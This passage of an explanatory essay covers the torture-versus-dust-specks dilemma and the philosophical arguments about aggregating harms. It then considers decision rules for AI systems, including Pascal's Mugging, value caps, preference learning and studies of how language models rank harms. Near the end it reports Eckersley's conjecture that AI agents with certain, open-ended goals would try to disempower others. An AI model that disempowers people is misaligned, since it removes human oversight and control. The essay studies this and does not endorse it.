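Philosophers call the top level only "weakly" separated from its neighbour but "strongly" separated from the level four steps down. No single step contains the kind of break that Unknown described, yet the two ends of the scale are still beyond comparison. However, replacing each of five top-level harms with a billion slightly milder ones would count as an improvement, which Bentham's Bulldog finds very hard to believe. He also objects that whether such a swap makes things worse would depend on how many other people are being tortured elsewhere in the galaxy. A ceiling on the total harm of the specks faced the same problem.

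### Would the lesser harms ever matter?

In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky argued that if serious harms had absolute priority, trivial harms would never affect a decision. Even thinking about them would waste time that could be spent preventing serious ones. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Peter Norvig about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm humans or let humans come to harm. If that law had strict priority over the other two, some tiny risk to a human would settle every choice, and the other laws would never affect what the robots did.

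Yudkowsky made the same point about the specks in the original debate. He argued that if a speck is less than 1/3^^^3 as bad as the torture, blinking it away is never worth the effort, because the same effort could go into something with more than a 1/3^^^3 chance of saving someone from torture.

One reader replied with a scale of four tiers: human extinction, individual lives, ordinary comforts and dust specks. In this view, a rational person would work on the highest tier until they could do nothing more that would predictably affect it, then move down to the next, while looking after themselves because an exhausted person prevents fewer disasters. But the reader conceded that in practice nobody would ever get to the specks, except when a speck might lead to something worse, which largely grants Yudkowsky's point. A defender can still say that specks are bad even if we never have time for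 them, but most people who choose the specks don't think that headaches should wait until torture has ended.

### Huemer's argument from risk

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asked what a believer in thresholds should do when an act only risks causing the graver harm. Suppose you can avoid a minor harm by accepting a one-in-10^12 chance that somebody will be tortured.

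If the threshold means you may never risk torture to avoid a trivial harm, you couldn't live an ordinary life, because almost anything you do has some tiny chance of leading to a torture. Bentham's Bulldog notes that you couldn't scratch an itchy nose if it raised your own risk of torture by one in a googolplex. If the threshold matters only when the torture is certain, it will almost never matter, since hardly anything is certain.

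The remaining option is to allow risks below some limit. Suppose one in 10^12 is below it, and you make 10^13 independent choices of this kind. The chance of at least one torture is then

1 − (1 − 10^−12)^(10^13) ≈ 1 − e^−10 ≈ 99.995%.

On average, you will have accepted ten tortures to prevent 10^13 minor harms. The policy permitted each choice but would have forbidden the whole series as a single act. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't cover cases where doing one act makes the other wrong. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, it isn't right to cut the red wire if you also cut the blue one.

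Huemer's plainer restatement, *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, describes a court that may convict anyone who is at least 95% likely to be guilty. It convicts two defendants, each 96% likely to be guilty. Each conviction meets the 95% standard, but there is a 7.84% chance that at least one of the defendants is innocent.

One response is to limit the total risk instead. Huemer objects that the standard of proof would then depend on a jury's history, so jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need near certainty the next time. Another response is to limit the risk to each possible victim. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A limit of 10% per person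 would rule out shooting the man, so to end the war the soldier would have to let the computer destroy a city.

A reader of the restatement offered a better reply. Rational people know that at least one of their beliefs is false, but they don't knowingly believe anything false. Similarly, a court can know that it will punish some innocent people without knowingly punishing any of them. This may help someone who holds that certain acts are always wrong. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* also defends moral constraints against the argument from risk, using formal results to separate several kinds of constraint. But a lexical threshold applies to outcomes, and ten tortures are just as bad even if nobody knows which choices caused them.

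Raph objected that all this concerns how to make decisions, not which outcomes are worse. Bentham's Bulldog restated the argument without a decision-maker. In this version, there are a great many galaxies that can't affect one another. If a tiny chance of one torture is better than 100 quintillion specks in a single galaxy, and the other galaxies don't affect that comparison, then the same is true in every galaxy. So with enough galaxies, a near-certainty of torture is better than a vast number of specks.

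A defender of the threshold can still insist that any chance of torture, however small, is worse than the specks, but that is much harder to believe than the original claim that torture itself is worse. The argument from risk seems to me a more serious problem for thresholds than Unknown's objection, because leaving the threshold's position vague does not solve it.

### One chance in 3^^^3

The early commenters applied the argument from risk to the dilemma itself when they compared a certain speck with one chance in 3^^^3 of torture. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a version in which people choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. He argued that if the risk of torture is small enough, each person is better off with the risk than with the speck, so we should choose the torture.

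One commenter said that if he lived for 3^^^3 days and faced this gamble every day, he would always take the speck, because otherwise the fifty years of torture would be inevitable. Another pointed out that torture wouldn't be inevitable, just as six rolls of a die often fail to produce a one. If the risks are independent, he has about a 37% chance of never being tortured. Yudkowsky's dilemma, however, has exactly one victim, so the matching gamble is a single lottery that somebody must lose, and the critics' original objection still applies.

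Ibrahim Dagher, who defends a ceiling on total harm, rejects the gamble even for one person. He would rather have a slightly worse speck for certain than an ordinary speck plus an unimaginably small chance of torture. A commenter asked people with this preference to consider a chance a googol times smaller than the chance that a stranger will break in and torture them in the next few minutes. The added chance is much harder to care about when they see it as a change to a risk they already run.

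### Whose claims count?

Someone who cares about the definite victim may not need a threshold. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on a man named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by shutting down the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, we justify an act to each person separately, and no single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

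But if we never add up claims, it is hard to explain why we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, tried to accommodate both judgements with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out in steps, which come down to this:

- Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
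- A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they are to begin with.
- A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing against it.
- We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

The third step needs a test of which claims are strong enough to count. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposed counting a person's claim only if we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of their legs than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would leave a stranger to fifty years of torture to avoid a speck in the eye. By this test, none of the 3^^^3 claims to avoid a speck counts, so we should choose the specks.

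This is a more attractive defence of choosing the specks than a lexical threshold. The specks still count when nothing much worse competes with them, so it makes sense to pay a penny to prevent them. No kind of pain has absolute priority, because which harms are relevant depends on the strongest claim on the other side. But there must still be a least severe harm that is relevant to the torture. The test may also exclude too much. If we couldn't sympathise with someone who refused to suffer a broken finger to save a stranger from torture, 3^^^3 broken fingers wouldn't count against the torture either.

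### The comparison with driving

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in "Comparing Harms" (1997) that most people already let small benefits outweigh deaths. A lower national speed limit would save lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, but few people think we are obliged to introduce one. Unknown made a similar point to the blog's readers, who would presumably each drive a little more slowly to save a life but didn't want to give up driving.

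A defender of limited aggregation can reply that each motorist accepts a small risk of death in return for their own convenience, so nobody has to weigh one person's death against other people's convenience. This reply works less well for pedestrians who never drive, but they too benefit from quick deliveries and ambulances.

This reply also seems to justify the torture. If we discount each person's claim by the probability of the harm, a 1/3^^^3 chance of torture gives someone a much weaker claim than a certain speck does, so everyone has reason to prefer a lottery that picks one person to be tortured. If we don't discount, the future victim of a road accident has a claim that no amount of convenience can outweigh, and we should stop driving. To allow driving but not the lottery, a defender has to find a relevant difference between them. One possible difference is that Yudkowsky's victim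 may already be identifiable when we choose, while traffic victims are not. That would justify choosing the specks in some versions of the dilemma, but not when a lottery picks the victim afterwards.

### Right one by one, wrong together

Joe Horton has argued that limited aggregation also goes wrong when choices are combined, even without any risk. Suppose claims range in strength from 0 to 100, and a claim is relevant if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. We can help either group A or group B:

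| Choice | Group A | Group B | Relevant totals | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 people at 100 | 1 person at 90 | 200 against 90 | A |
| Second | 1,000,000 people at 40 | 10 people at 80 | 40,000,000 against 800 | A |
| Both combined | All of the above | All of the above | 200 against 890 | B |

In the second choice, the million claims are just strong enough to count against claims of 80. In the combined choice they are weighed against a claim of 90, so they no longer count, and the two groups that lose the separate choices win. An agent who made the choices separately would help group A both times, although the same principle forbids doing so in a single act.

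The example also shows another oddity that Horton identified. Suppose we start from the second choice and add two people with claims of 100 to group A and one person with a claim of 90 to group B. Group A then goes from winning to losing, even though it gained more people and their claims are stronger.

Horton called the choice between these two kinds of result a fatal dilemma. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* argues that it is neither fatal nor a dilemma. One possible defence is that such reversals are to be expected if a claim's relevance depends on which claims compete with it. On this view, the million people's claims stop counting because someone now has a much stronger competing claim. An agent who knows that both choices are coming could also treat them as a single choice. But whether the million people get help would then depend on who happened to need it in an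 unrelated emergency, and they could reasonably object that the emergency has nothing to do with them.

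## What does the dilemma imply for an AI that weighs harms to vast numbers of people?

A person can choose the specks without knowing which principle justifies the choice. An AI that makes such choices has to follow some rule, whether its designers write it down or the AI learns it in training, and that rule will also apply to cases nobody anticipated.

Yudkowsky compared the dilemma to an input that crashes a program, and for an AI the comparison is almost literal. A commenter on "Circular Altruism" guessed that he cared about such an extreme case because an AI project would presumably need a formal ethics that works "right up to limit cases". Another wondered whether an AI would need a formula for summing discomfort over many people, and who would get to write it. Under the original post, one reader said that an AI that chose the torture, against the known wishes of practically everyone,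 would be "rather unfriendly".

### Pascal's Mugging

Yudkowsky described a related problem in the same month as the dust specks dilemma. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The fourth arrow makes this number vastly larger than 3^^^3. The name comes from Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, but here the stakes are finite.

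The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an AI that multiplies the number of deaths by their probability may still have to pay. Solomonoff induction, a formal method for assigning probabilities, halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can specify 3^^^^3, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

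Most people would laugh and walk away, but Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI has no separate common sense to overrule its code. If it added up harms without limit, tiny differences between absurd scenarios would decide everything it did, and the fate of the Earth would hardly matter. He had no satisfactory solution. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* later presented the problem as a dialogue that ends with Pascal handing over his wallet.

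One commenter objected that refusing to pay might just as easily save the people as kill them. Others replied that people carry out their threats more often than chance would predict, and that even a tiny difference is enough to favor paying. If the chance that a threat to kill 3^^^3 people is real were one in the square root of 3^^^3, the expected number of deaths would still be the square root of 3^^^3. A better objection is that paying invites other liars to try the same trick. That is a good reason for a person to refuse, but an AI that adds up harms without limit would treat any ordinary cost of future muggings as trivial compared with the expected deaths.

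If an AI would torture one person to spare 3^^^3 people a dust speck, anyone might be able to get it to torture someone by making up a story about harm to 3^^^3 people.

A cap on total value lets an AI ignore threats of vast harm if they are unlikely enough. Suppose an AI treats no loss as worse than a trillion deaths. A threat with a probability of 10^−20 then counts for at most 10^12 × 10^−20 = 10^−8 deaths, which the AI can ignore. But a threat with a one-in-a-million chance of being true can still count for a million deaths. Lowering the cap would reduce that number, but it would also worsen a familiar problem with caps, which is that the AI becomes nearly indifferent to how far a real disaster exceeds them. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes disregarding very unlikely outcomes instead, but concedes that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Huemer's argument about many small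 risks also applies to any such cut-off.

### One choice under three rules

Suppose an AI must choose between letting one person lose 1,000,000 units of well-being and letting each of N other people lose 0.001 units. Everyone starts out equally well off. The table shows whom the AI would spare under three rules, first when the large loss is certain and then when it has a one-in-10^12 chance of happening.

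| Rule | Large loss is certain | Large loss has a 10^−12 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all losses | The crowd, once N passes one billion | The crowd, even if N is 1 |
| Protect the worst-off person | The one person, whatever N is | Depends on whether the AI compares expected losses or worst possible losses |
| Lexical threshold between the two losses | The one person, whatever N is | The one person, whatever N is |

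Protecting the worst-off person and applying a lexical threshold lead to the same choice when the loss is certain, but they can lead to different choices when many people face serious harm. Suppose either one person loses 1,000,000 units or a thousand people lose 999,999 each. Protecting the worst-off person would mean sacrificing the thousand. A defender of the threshold can add up losses above it, and would save the thousand.

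Designers can also give the worst-off extra weight without giving them absolute priority. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines a prioritarian rule that multiplies the expected utility of the worst-off group by a number k greater than 1. If k is 1,000 and the AI adds up losses person by person, the specks outweigh the torture once N passes a trillion. But the rule as written uses each group's expected utility, which is an average per person, so N has no effect and the specks never outweigh the torture. A programmer who chose averages for convenience would therefore make the AI choose the specks for any N, without noticing that this settles Yudkowsky's question.

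Technical convenience can also favour adding. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) sums people's welfare, while acknowledging that a sum ignores how welfare is distributed. It also considers maximising the lowest welfare or the product of everyone's welfare. Under either alternative, one person at zero makes the result zero, which is a problem for privacy methods that limit how much any individual's data can affect the outcome.

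Medical triage uses additive trade-offs on a more familiar scale. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes referral decisions by the number of needless referrals that count as much as one missed emergency. If the ratio is ten to one and p is the probability of an emergency, a model should refer a patient whenever 10p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p is above one in eleven. With a lexical threshold, no number of needless referrals could outweigh one missed emergency, so the model would have to refer everyone with any chance of an emergency.

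### Rules that nothing may override

Norvig's point that a strict First Law would determine everything Asimov's robots did also applies to this last policy. Much of the trouble comes from the clause that forbids letting humans come to harm through inaction. Without it, a robot could usually obey the law by harming nobody, and could then follow its other instructions. So an absolute ban on committing torture is much less likely to determine everything an AI does than an absolute priority on preventing it, although designers would still have to decide how much risk of causing torture the ban allows.

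Such a ban could make sense even for someone who thinks the specks are worse. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky suggested that people prefer unconditional social rules partly because conditional ones are easier to manipulate. He thought a government would exploit a loophole that let it torture legally. He was explaining why people talk as if some values could never be traded off, and he denied that this is true of any value. But his point about manipulation applies strongly to an AI that strangers can talk to, because a liar could invoke an exception for 3^^^3 victims by claiming that many people were at risk.

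### Can an AI learn the rule from people?

Eckersley (2019) argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that no AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should have a single, certain objective. He starts from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proof that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six consequences that most people find unacceptable. One is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a population of very happy people. Another is that no number of excellent lives can make up for one person's welfare falling from just above zero to just below it.

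These two consequences resemble the opposite answers to Yudkowsky's question, since a large enough number always decides the matter in the first and never does in the second. Eckersley doesn't discuss the specks, and Arrhenius's theorem concerns populations of different sizes, whereas the dilemma involves the same people either way. But in both cases, a set of plausible judgements ranks the options in a circle. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build one way of breaking the circle into a machine while people disagree so much about how to break it.

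Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of options. Eckersley argued that this does not avoid the need for a theory, because these people have the same conflicting intuitions, and a system that turns their choices into one ranking will still have to violate some of those intuitions.

Suppose 90% of people judge B worse than A, 90% judge C worse than B, and 90% judge A worse than C. A standard method gives each outcome one score and predicts people's choices from the differences between scores. Because the three percentages are the same, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores, so the system treats people as indifferent between the outcomes even though 90% agreed on each comparison.

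The same method records how often people choose an option, not how much is at stake for them. If a thousand people facing specks and one facing torture all vote for their own interests, the torture wins by a thousand to one, but if they all vote as compassionate outsiders, the specks probably win. The result would then depend more on which question the designers asked than on anything the AI learned about the harms.

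### How do language models trade numbers against severity?

Researchers have started to measure these trade-offs in existing models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presented models with outcomes of the form "N units of X", fitted a logarithmic curve to the value of each good, and calculated how much of one good a model would exchange for another. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

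A model that valued dust specks on a logarithmic curve would still choose the torture, if the curve held for numbers as large as 3^^^3. On such a curve, going from 10 people to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which resembles scope insensitivity. But 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high, and taking its logarithm removes only one of those threes.

These exchange rates may not predict how a model will behave. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted similar rankings to outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness or 60 giant pandas from death, then made the outcomes depend on whether a model succeeded at a task. It reports a gap between what the models seemed to value and how they behaved.

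The other reason is that averaging a model's answers can make it appear to have a ranking that it doesn't have. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six levels of severity and presenting each pair in both orders. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking if the model only had to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. Only eight did if the threshold was 90%. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the inconsistencies in it, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five appeared to have a stable ranking.

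The test didn't vary how many people suffered or let the models reason before answering, and reasoning might have made them more consistent. But if a model's ranking of two harms depends on which one is listed first, its answer to the specks question won't show much about its values.

*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 90 dilemmas. The models had at most 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Without instructions about priorities, nine of the ten put avoiding direct harm above reducing total harm. The models also followed rules such as "avoid killing" more reliably than instructions to minimise total harm.

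Many of the dilemmas also vary who causes the harm, so a model's answers may not reflect a preference for the specks. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, like people, judge pulling a lever to divert a trolley differently from pushing a man into its path. A model that refuses to push him may object to the push itself and still think that enough small harms outweigh a large one.

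The scoring in *CORDA* imitates lexical priority with ordinary numbers. Each rule gets a score from 0 to 1 and a weight. With three rules and scores that change in steps of 0.1, the weights are 220, 20 and 1. The smallest improvement on the top rule is worth 22 points, more than the 21 points for perfect scores on both of the others. This works only because each score has a maximum. If the lowest rule gave points for every speck prevented, preventing enough specks would outweigh the top rule.

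How a question presents the numbers can also affect a model's answer. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed. As this ratio rose, some models favoured sacrifice more when they read the dilemma as text, but their answers hardly changed when they saw the dilemma as an image. The analysis treats sacrificing one person to save two the same as sacrificing two to save four, so it can't show whether the absolute number of people affects a model's answers.

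### Staying uncertain and asking people

Eckersley proposed making the AI's objective uncertain. In one version, the AI can treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank. It must leave at least two pairs unranked in any circle of comparisons, because if it left only one, the remaining comparisons and Transitivity would determine how that pair ranks.

In another version, the AI has a probability for each judgement that one outcome is better than another. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one judgement in a circle of n, so the probabilities that each judgement is wrong add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. In the circle of A, B and C, at least one judgement that seemed clear has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

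Consistent probabilities require surprisingly little doubt about any one step in Yudkowsky's chain. With more than a billion steps, an AI could have less than a one-in-a-billion doubt about each step and still be just as sure that the torture was worse than the specks. It would then see almost no reason to ask anyone for help. Consistency doesn't make an AI cautious about this dilemma unless its designers also give it substantial doubt about whether the torture is worse than the specks.

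Eckersley suggested that an AI with such doubt could act when one option is more likely to be best by a set margin, and otherwise ask for human supervision. He also conjectured that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will disempower only agents that threaten a wide range of goals. If he is right, uncertainty would be useful even if it never led to a better answer about the specks.

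The obvious objection is that an undecided AI still affects what happens. Yudkowsky made this point to readers who wouldn't choose, citing a remark by Norvig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that refusing to act is like refusing to let time pass. The scoring in *CORDA* likewise treats a refusal as a choice of whatever happens by default. Eckersley accepted that an uncertain AI will sometimes violate people's principles, if only by inaction. Requiring a wider margin before such an AI acts reduces mistakes but increases delay.

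This objection shows that deferring isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that the AI should decide alone. People can argue with a human decision and reverse it next time, which seems a good reason to ask them whenever there is time. When there isn't, the result depends on what the designers told the AI to do while it waits for an answer.
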